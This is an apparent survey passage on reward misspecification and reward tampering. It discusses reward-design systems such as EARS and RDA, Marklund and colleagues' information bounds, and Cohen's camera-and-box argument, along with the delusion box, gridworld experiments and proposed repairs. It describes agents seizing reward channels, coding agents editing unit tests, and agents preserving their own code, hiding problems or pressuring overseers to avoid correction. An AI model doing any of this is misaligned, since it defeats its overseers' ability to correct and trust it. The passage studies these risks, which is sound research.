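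Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two hidden true rewards for each. They measured the results with the alignment coefficient on 500 real trajectories. In one version of the insulin task, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. EARS scored 0.85 when a language model used the same description to label imagined pairs for it. A much more detailed description of the true reward did not help the direct method, which scored 0.21. EARS did worse than the direct method in one version of the traffic task, scoring about zero with the realistic description, compared with 0.27.

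EARS also did well when a simulated labeller gave answers based on the true reward. I give this result less weight because the researchers fitted that labeller to the same 500 trajectories they used for the final test. No people labelled any pairs, so it is unclear whether a doctor, for example, could choose sensibly between runs that might be physically impossible.

### Watching a separate measure during training

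Checks on sample trajectories can't cover behaviour that nobody has imagined, so during training the designer should also track a measure of the intended task that the learner isn't trained on, such as the share of Pac-Man mazes cleared without a capture. If the reward keeps rising while this measure falls, the learner has probably found a fault in the reward. The measure must not share that fault. For example, if the same image judge supplied both the reward and the success rate, both would rise together.

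In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of this divergence. They trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in several environments, including the three that EARS later used. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, the precision of actions and the noise in observations. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

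Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true aim was a short average journey time. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway. Above a certain size, the network stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the cars on the motorway moving fast. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior.

Later evidence on the effect of model size is more mixed. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also in 2022, trained a smaller and a larger language model against the same reward model. Both ended up with a similar gap between that reward model's score and the score from a better reward model that stood in for human judgement. So a larger model doesn't always exploit a faulty reward more. Its ability to use the actions available to it may matter more than its size. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in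 *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, mention recent reports of coding agents that changed the unit tests meant to check their work. An agent can do this only if it can edit those files and knows what they do.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

A language model can take over much of the trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a model write several reward functions as code, trains an agent on each, then has the model improve the best one using training statistics. *RF-Agent*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), keeps every attempt in a tree instead of only the best. The model can go back to an earlier branch, change a reward's structure or weights, combine parts of successful rewards, or deliberately try something different. They found that this beat earlier methods on 17 simulated control tasks.

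These systems learn from numbers such as the success rate, which don't show whether an agent pushed a package to its destination or threw it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that watches the agent. The system, RDA, splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards. After training an agent on each reward, it scores videos of every subtask and describes what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward code, and repeats the process five times.

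In one example, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With an early version of the reward, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. It always reached the target, but a separate model, GPT-4.1, gave it only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. RDA detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so pushing with the torso or only one hand earned nothing for moving the package. After further revisions, the rating reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's own reward.

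The table shows averages over 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. "Follows instruction" is GPT-4.1's rating.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (dense reward) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

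Analyzing video of the agent seems to have produced the improvement. On two of the tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka that reused its best trained agents raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 1.

The ratings need some caution because no people judged the videos. RDA uses one model to select rewards by how good the results look, and another model then rates those results, so behaviour that fools both would score well. The researchers wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks themselves. The original rewards weren't designed to satisfy those instructions, which may explain part of their low rating.

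The process also takes a lot of computation, since one humanoid task requires 40 training runs (eight candidates in each of five rounds). Every run used the same learning algorithm, so RDA could be overfitting its rewards to that algorithm, much as the participants in Booth and colleagues' study did.

### How far patching can go

Each round of revision, whether by a person or a language model, fixes a fault that has already been noticed. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch any particular failure, but they worry that a very capable agent in a complex world has too many possible failures for anyone to find and exclude in advance. They formalized this concern as a theorem about how much information a safe reward must contain.

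In this model, the designer's true reward $r^*$ gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome can be an entire history, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. The agent receives only an approximation $\hat r$, learns exactly how its environment works, and then follows the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$.

A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies somewhere between two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the average true value when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

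Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected value is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits the approximate reward contains about the true reward. The designer has to provide at least that many, whether as code, examples or answers to questions.

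On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the attainability of outcome $o$, which is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring about exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome. The other factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two biased coins differ. One lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true value behind $\bar V$. The divergence is large when good outcomes are rare among those an arbitrary goal would lead to.

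Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million. With logarithms in base 2, the second factor is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits},$$

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simple case explains the multiplication. Suppose each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million groups, and only the outcomes in one group will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which group. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest approximate reward, so the reward has to rank a good outcome first in nearly as many groups as the threshold requires. Raising the share of such groups from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

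A person's choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 2.3 million choices to provide 2.3 million bits. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for an Atari game. But 2.3 million bits fit in a file of less than 300 kilobytes, and the number of bits needed becomes prohibitive only under more extreme assumptions. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

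In Pac-Man, by contrast, a good agent can nearly always clear the maze. If the designer treats all ways of clearing it as one outcome, that outcome's attainability is close to 1 and the bound is only about 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why people struggle with rewards for small tasks like the food-and-water grid.

### Outcomes that resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a power grid ran safely all year would then reveal nothing about a year that was identical except for one log entry. Real designers and reward models generalise, so this is a serious limitation, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge.

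Their Theorem 2 covers an extreme form of generalisation. It sorts outcomes into cells, gives every outcome in a cell the same value, and treats the values of different cells as independent. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of whole cells. If an agent could reach some cell with 10 percent probability, the example above would need only about 23 bits instead of 2.3 million.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation probably won't help much. If the result of each action is certain, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome. I find this the weakest step in their argument. A broad cell such as "the grid keeps running and the agent changes nothing" contains a huge number of detailed histories. Each is very unlikely to be attainable, but an agent could bring about at least one of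 them in almost any environment. If the designer values them all about equally, the bound is small.

The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what is attainable. Human preferences developed in the actual world, so some connection seems likely. None of this shows that a very capable agent with a fixed reward would be safe, since 23 bits is only a lower bound and more may be needed.

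### Limiting the agent instead

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem concerns an agent that doesn't pursue the reward as hard as it can. Let $P_0$ choose at random among the best policies available without any knowledge. The constrained agent picks the distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the further the agent can move from $P_0$ to pursue the reward. By the theorem, however few bits the designer can provide, some approximate reward and some $\lambda$ above zero make the agent do better than it could without knowledge. The only special condition is that some policies in $P_0$ are sometimes truly better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

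Developers of language models already do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from its original policy or stop training early. But the theorem doesn't specify which $\lambda$ to use or how large the benefit will be. Most of the agent's ability goes unused if $\lambda$ is too small, and the original problem returns if it is too large.

The theorems also don't cover a designer who keeps correcting the reward while the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues expect such correction to reduce how much the designer must specify in advance, since the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This works only if the agent's mistakes are small enough to recover from and the designer notices them in time.

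## When the learner pursues the signal itself

Even if the designer's reward function ranks every outcome correctly, the learner still has to work out what makes its reward go up, because it receives only a number through the reward channel.

In the Physical Atari system, a robot plays Pac-Man while a camera reads the rewards from tags on a screen. Reward could come from scoring points in the game (the event hypothesis) or from the camera picking up the right tags (the signal hypothesis). Both hypotheses fit everything the robot has experienced, because it has never scored without the tags changing or seen them change without scoring. They make different predictions only about situations that haven't happened yet, such as someone holding a printed tag in front of the camera.

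### The box and the camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable planner would test these hypotheses and end up pursuing the signal. Their main example avoids the problem of writing a good reward function by assuming a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and gives it to the agent as its reward.

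Cohen goes through the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. To plan well, the agent needs a model of what causes its reward. Its past rewards all match the number on the box, and they also all match the number the camera saw.
2. Unless the agent starts with a strong bias, it considers both explanations plausible.
3. The two explanations favour different plans, so finding out which is right could greatly increase its future reward.
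4. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the paper, which refutes the event hypothesis.
5. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and to keep that control for as long as possible.

The agent makes no error here, because the signal hypothesis correctly describes the machine the designer built. The box can affect the reward only through the camera, so any experiment that separates the two will show that the reward follows the camera, even though the designer meant it to follow the number on the box.

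The last step is dangerous because the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere, as Cohen and Hutter point out in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

The argument needs six assumptions. The examples in the last column are mostly Cohen's own.

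| | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow program that never has to work out a new task |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks information when that is worthwhile | An agent designed to be pessimistic |
| 3 | It has no strong initial bias towards the event hypothesis | A chess program |
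| 4 | Experiments are cheap | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
| 5 | Some plan open to it would give it lasting control of the channel | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6 | It would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it | An agent no more capable than its overseers |

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that pursues the signal. The last two are needed only for the conclusion that people couldn't stop it.

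### When the test is worthwhile

A rough calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the agent averages 0.6 per step by doing its task, could get 1 per step by controlling the camera, and loses one step's reward by running the test. If the signal hypothesis has probability $p$ and there are $N$ steps left, testing pays when

$$0.4\,p\,N > 0.6, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1.5}{N}.$$

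The signal hypothesis needs a probability above 0.15 percent with 1,000 steps left, but only above 1.5 in a million with a million steps left. These thresholds ignore the effort of gaining control and the risk that someone switches the agent off. At the other extreme, Cohen agrees that an agent shouldn't run a test if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards count.

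For AIXI, which halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program, these thresholds correspond to small differences in program length. If the signal hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down than the event hypothesis, the agent with 1,000 steps left should not run the test. For the agent with a million steps left, 20 bits are enough. A fairly small bias would protect even a far-sighted agent, but the designer would have to make sure that it favored the event hypothesis.

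### Objections to the assumptions

The third assumption seems the most important, because the agent's experience before the test doesn't change the relative weights of the two hypotheses. Cohen accepts that the assumption probably fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a way of interfering with that computer. But an agent that does useful work in the world has to model computers and cameras anyway. Once its model contains both the box and the camera, pointing to either may take about the same number of bits.

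The interviewers suggested training the agent on counterexamples, by sometimes putting paper in front of the camera and marking those rewards as invalid. If a person marks them invalid by pressing a button, the signal hypothesis becomes "reward is the number the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button", which is only slightly longer and again fits all the data. Cohen thinks enough of these complications might make the agent ignore the signal hypothesis, and would like researchers to look into it.

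A common objection to the first assumption is that training by reward need not make an agent think about reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well from the first few tries, the agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". This reply is convincing for agents that must discover new goals as they go, but much less so for an agent that already knows its task when training ends.

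*Reward Function Design* explains that many agents judge complex plans with a learned value function, an estimate that training has shaped to resemble the reward, rather than with the reward itself. Such an agent might understand that covering the camera would produce high rewards and still rate the plan poorly, much as a person can know that a drug is pleasurable and not want to take it. But if the agent ever covers the camera, the high reward will raise the value it assigns to doing so again, so its safety depends on never trying.

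Cohen doesn't think the second assumption is inevitable, and has designed an agent that violates it, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. The fourth assumption is likely to hold for those agents too, since a capable agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

The fifth and sixth assumptions are harder to assess. The interviewers noted that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether other advanced agents could act as guards. Cohen replies that the guards would want to control their own reward channels, so the first agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them. He also thinks that giving two agents opposite goals, so that each blocks the other, would probably be unstable because one will eventually gain an advantage.

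Cohen also doubts that weaker agents would cause similar problems, since people would switch them off. If so, an agent that could be stopped has a reason to leave the camera alone, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do with more power. But this argument relies on people noticing the problem. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled the people judging it, even though it had no plan to take control.

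### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the agent the means to tamper from the start. Everything the environment sends passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program $d_t$, so that it observes

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $o^e_t$ is what the environment really sent. At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI.

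| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, since the box hides the environment |

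An agent that is unsure whether the box exists should still use it once the probability $P$ is high enough. If the agent tries to use the box, its average reward is at least $P$. If it doesn't, its average reward is at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is its usual reward when there is a box, and where we generously assume a perfect reward of 1 when there isn't. It should therefore use the box at the latest when

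$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.6$, this is 71 percent. The true threshold is probably lower, because honest work rarely earns a perfect reward.

The reinforcement learner has to change only the reward, so it can still see the world as it is. Ring and Orseau use this in a second set-up, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, because it already gets the maximum reward at every step and only has to make sure this continues. This is close to the last step in Cohen's argument, although Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results informally.

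Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already knows about the box, whereas Cohen and colleagues explain why it would look for one. The basic worry is older than either paper. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could not then use the channel to train it.

### Rewards calculated from a picture

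Alex Turner has argued that for some types of reward function, no choice of parameters leads to good behaviour. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a camera image. The reward is highest when every value with a positive weight is at its maximum and every value with a negative weight is at zero. If the designer rewards blue, for example, the best picture is pure blue. An agent that plans as well as AIXI would put such a picture in front of its camera and make sure nobody removed it. Turner concludes that every reward function of this type leads to disaster with AIXI, except the one that is always zero.

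Scoring several frames together doesn't solve the problem. If the reward depends on the last four frames, a short film loop can earn the maximum reward, so the agent needs a screen instead of a photograph. Rewards from a vision-language model have the same problem, since some picture must get the model's highest score.

The conclusion depends on how easily the agent can control the camera. For a weak robot with a camera fixed to the ceiling, the easiest way to produce a picture of a tidy room may be to tidy the room. An agent that plans better and has a wider range of actions can more easily produce that picture without tidying the room.

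### Experiments in small grids

Several small experiments let agents choose between doing a task and corrupting the reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors. The agent at first searches for the ordinary source of reward. Once the tile is close enough for the agent to include it in its plans, the agent goes straight there and then sits still, receiving the maximum reward at every step. *AIXIjs* calls this "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward-maximising agent to do.

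Agents without a model of the world can learn similar behaviour by accident. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues reward an agent for every tomato that looks watered, and one square contains a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Two standard learning algorithms learned to use the bucket and neglected the tomatoes. *DQN agent in toy control problem* implements a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong with six movable blocks on a 5-by-7 grid. The agent is supposed to push exactly one block into a hole, and a camera along the bottom row checks this. An agent can learn to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push several others into the hole.

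Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also tested a partial remedy in their 2017 study of corrupted reward channels. A standard learner looks for the square with the highest observed reward, while a quantiliser chooses at random among the squares whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose four squares have observed and true rewards of 0.9, and a fifth has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learner chooses the fifth square and gets a true reward of 0. A quantiliser that chooses equally among all five gets an average true reward of 0.72. This works only if most of the high observed rewards are genuine.

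In each case, the researchers made the false reward easy to find, so it isn't surprising that the agents found it. The experiments confirm that ordinary learning methods will exploit a faulty channel, but they provide little evidence for the stronger claim that an agent would on its own think of the experiment with the piece of paper.

### The prior also steers behaviour

Two agents with the same reward function and the same experience can still behave differently if they started with different beliefs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how extreme this can be for AIXI. AIXI's starting beliefs weight each program by its length, which depends on the universal computer that runs it. In pure prediction, the choice of computer changes the number of errors by a limited amount. Leike and Hutter prove that there is no similar limit on how it affects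 AIXI's actions.

They build the "dogmatic prior" described earlier from any computable policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ that gives zero reward after a departure from $\pi$ but otherwise behaves just as AIXI would normally expect. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the ordinary mixture and $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent gives $\nu$ about 91 percent of the weight. These shares never change while it follows $\pi$, because both parts predict exactly the same observations. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so departing from $\pi$ has a value of at most 0.09, even if the ordinary mixture predicts perfect rewards for doing so. As long as $\pi$ is worth more than 0.1, the agent sticks to it.

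In one demonstration of this problem, an agent in a harmless grid starts out 99 percent sure that all the neighbouring squares are traps, so it never moves.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" goes further for an agent that only cares about its first $m$ steps. It uses a computer whose programs all begin with $m$ random bits, which scramble the agent's $m$ actions. The agent then expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does, so every policy is equally good under this prior. This computer is very artificial, since even its shortest program has more than $m$ bits. But the results show that "maximise expected reward" doesn't determine AIXI's behaviour until someone also specifies the prior. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment.

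A designer could give the agent a dogmatic prior that touching the camera leads to zero reward forever, and the agent would then never run Cohen's test of the event and signal hypotheses. However, the designer would need to write down a good policy in advance, and the prior would also deter the agent from improving on it. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy for bad priors, but that would also make the agent more likely to put a piece of paper in front of the camera.

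### Assigning value to the world instead of the signal

One proposed repair is to give the agent a utility function that rates what happens in its model of the world. In AIXI's formula, a utility $U(q, a)$ could replace the sum of rewards, where $q$ is a program that might be running the world and $a$ is the agent's sequence of actions. The agent would choose actions to maximise

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, a),$$

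including only programs that fit its observations so far. If $U$ counts the dots that Pac-Man eats in each simulated world, then covering the camera adds nothing, because the agent's own model predicts that no dots will disappear.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defends this approach by comparing it with human motives. Hibbard avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because Hibbard's model of the world predicts that addiction would damage health and family relationships, and the decision doesn't depend on how pleasurable the drug is.

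This removes the reason to fake the signal, but the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. He is right, but an accurate model isn't enough. AIXI's candidates are arbitrary programs that predict observations, with no labels showing which part represents a dot, let alone a healthy person. The designer has to write a $U$ that finds these things in programs nobody has seen before. Describing the goal in ordinary language doesn't avoid this problem. As Cohen points out in Hear This Idea, someone still has to turn the words into a rule for choosing actions.

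In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed another kind of utility-based agent, which assigns utility to its history of actions and observations. Such a utility function is easier to define because the history is data the agent has. However, critics noted that such an agent may be able to fake its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal depends on its observations, does this with the delusion box.

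Wyeth and Hutter gave this type of agent a more rigorous mathematical basis in 2025. They were partly motivated by the concern that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose. Their version of AIXI can maximise almost any utility function defined on histories, with or without rewards, as long as the function is continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history almost determines its utility.

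To show why some such condition is necessary, they consider an agent that can press a button once, at any time $t$, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. Continuity also excludes some natural goals. For example, a utility of 1 if Pac-Man is never caught and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because capture always remains possible.

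Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions. They also prove that, under further conditions, a program can approximate that policy's value ever more closely from below if the agent assumes the worst whenever its hypotheses stop making predictions. The designer therefore has many more goals to choose from, but still has to choose one. Neither result prevents the agent from faking its observations. A utility function could penalise actions that look like tampering, since actions are part of the history, but the agent would have a reason to find tampering that the penalty missed.

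### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another repair is for cases where the agent could change the program that calculates its reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend judging every plan by the reward function that is running now. If $R_k$ is the reward function at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the predicted state, an ordinary planner at step $t$ maximises the first of these sums, and their agent maximises the second:

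$$\sum_{k \ge t} R_k(s_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k \ge t} R_t(s_k).$$

Suppose Pac-Man can edit its reward code so that a dot gives a reward of 1,000 instead of 10. Editing the code and then eating ten dots is worth 10,000 in the first sum but 100 in the second. Editing the code takes time and doesn't produce any more dots, so an agent that maximizes the second sum has no reason to do it.

This depends on the agent having the reward function as code that it can apply to predicted states. AIXI has only a history of numbers, and Cohen's box is outside the agent. The agent may also have a reason to stop the designer from correcting a mistake in the reward function, since a corrected agent would do worse by the current one. Planning as if the current function will stay in place would remove that reason, but the agent's plans would then be wrong whenever the designer did change it.

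The current reward function can also receive false inputs. If it counts the dots in a camera image, the agent can still gain reward by faking the image. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and combine the principle with others that make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the true state.

When people train a reward function through feedback, an agent might find a way to cause an update that replaces the function with one that always gives the maximum reward. If the agent judges plans by its present reward function, such an update no longer benefits it directly. But if its task is to satisfy whatever people eventually approve of, it could still gain by influencing their approval.

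### Treating rewards as evidence

A reward can also serve as information about the intended task. Dewey's 2011 paper describes an agent that is unsure which utility function is correct, so it maximises the average utility across the candidates, weighted by how likely each is given its experience. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx compares reward to perception. The image on a person's retina provides information about an object's distance, but the person cares about the object itself. A reward that the agent has manufactured is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

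Suppose the agent is unsure whether the designer wants it to eat dots or chase ghosts. If it gets a reward of 1 after eating a dot, it becomes more likely that the designer wants it to eat dots. But if the agent held a printed tag in front of the camera, it would get a reward of 1 whichever task the designer had in mind. That reward is equally probable under both hypotheses, so a Bayesian update leaves their weights unchanged. Since the agent isn't trying to collect the number itself, it gains nothing by showing the tag.

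This removes the motive to tamper as long as the agent correctly understands how the reward relates to the task. The designer still has to give the agent that understanding. If one of the tasks the agent initially considers plausible is getting the camera to see this tag, holding up the tag is a good way to do it.

Cohen sees the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers a person's goal from what the person does. Every recorded action reliably put a human-like action into the agent's memory, so the agent could conclude that this was the person's goal and take control of the machine to keep such recordings going. Cohen grants that an agent might initially find this hypothesis less plausible than the one about the box and the camera.

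A related method, value reinforcement learning, uses rewards to learn a utility function. Roughly, the agent may take an action only if the reward it expects matches the reward predicted by its beliefs about the true utility. The agent expects a reward of 1 for holding up a tag regardless of the task, so the rule excludes this action. The designer doesn't need to list every form of tampering, but the rule can fail if the agent's beliefs are wrong.

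### Limiting reach or horizon

The remaining repairs make it harder or less worthwhile for the agent to take control. The simplest is to shorten the agent's horizon. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward has little reason to take over the world, because that would probably take longer. But Cohen warns that the agent may be able to stop the clock that marks the end of the hour. If stopping it takes an hour and a half, the safety margin is only half an hour.

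Cohen has also suggested sealing the agent in a room with its operator, who asks questions and rewards good answers. The agent can only display text, and the episode ends before the operator can leave, so anything that happens outside comes too late to affect the agent's reward. The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes, so it can become knowledgeable despite its short horizon. However, it could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, and others would benefit only through what the operator understood and remembered.

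A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model of the world predicts for it. For example, it would avoid covering the camera as long as the event hypothesis remained plausible, since that hypothesis predicts no benefit. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen expects it to do better in practice but can't say exactly how pessimistic it should be. It needs enough pessimism to keep it from pursuing the signal itself, but too much would limit it to what the mentor has already shown.

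Quantilisers can also imitate people, choosing only from the things a person might do that have the highest expected reward. Cohen thinks that choosing from the best trillionth could be very useful and still safe if the model of the person were perfect. But real models have to allow for uncertainty. If a model lacks data and so gives a one-in-a-million chance that the person would choose a disastrous plan, that is a million times the probability the plan needs to fill the whole top trillionth. As a fix, Cohen suggests a model that leaves some probability unassigned and requests more demonstrations when it is uncertain. Cohen would prefer that people use plain imitation and none of the other methods.

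### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents of this kind learn mainly from long periods of their own experience, with rewards that come from measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would select and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time.

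Here the event is the user becoming fitter and the signal is the data from a watch. At first, the agent's observations would fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the user becoming fitter and the hypothesis that it depends on the data. The agent could test them by getting someone else to wear the watch, or by changing the data on its way to the reward network, and it would find that reward follows the data.

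The proposal also makes several of Cohen's assumptions more likely to hold. Silver and Sutton complain that training on human data and feedback has reduced the need for value functions, exploration and world models (a commenter quotes the passage under *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes's critique of their essay). Agents that have all three, and that pursue goals over months or years, are better able to discover how the reward channel works and have more to gain from controlling it.

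To address the risk of a badly chosen reward, Silver and Sutton suggest that the system could change the reward function when people show concern, for instance before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. This is a reasonable way to correct mistakes in the reward function if people notice them in time, but Byrnes argues that it doesn't solve the alignment problem. People's concern reaches the system as another signal, and an agent that expects a correction to lower its reward may do better by hiding the problem or pressuring people into saying they are satisfied.

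One repair above is to make the agent treat the watch as evidence about fitness. It would then gain nothing by strapping the watch to someone else, but Silver and Sutton's agent learns to maximise a reward calculated from the data. Another repair, a shorter horizon, would reduce the danger, but it would also reduce the long-term planning that they want.

Humans are a counterexample, since they learn from rewards but mostly don't seize control of them. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that evolution had a very long time to adjust the brain to avoid the most harmful kinds of reward hacking. The result may be a mixture of partial solutions that would be hard to copy. Another commenter expects that adding more reinforcement learning without solving the problem will either make agents much more capable but not much safer, or produce agents that exploit their rewards so much that they are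 of little use. The second outcome would be easy to notice, because the health readings on the user's watch would be excellent even though the user was no fitter.

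## What trained agents come to pursue

Unlike the idealised planners in the previous section, which maximise reward by definition, agents that learn by trial and error don't have this goal built in. Training changes them so that they earn more reward, but an agent can earn plenty of reward while pursuing something else that usually goes along with it. The difference shows only in new situations where pursuing that other thing no longer leads to reward.

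### Two views of what reward does

In a simple policy-gradient method, each action changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ on input $s$, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that makes this action more likely. The return $G$ and the step size $\alpha$ set how far the weights move. A high return therefore makes the network more likely to repeat the action, but $G$ is not one of the network's inputs, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent it.

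Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action and need not become the agent's goal. Training selects for high reward, but if the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in a room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Turner adds that if an agent such as the trash robot described earlier already cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead.

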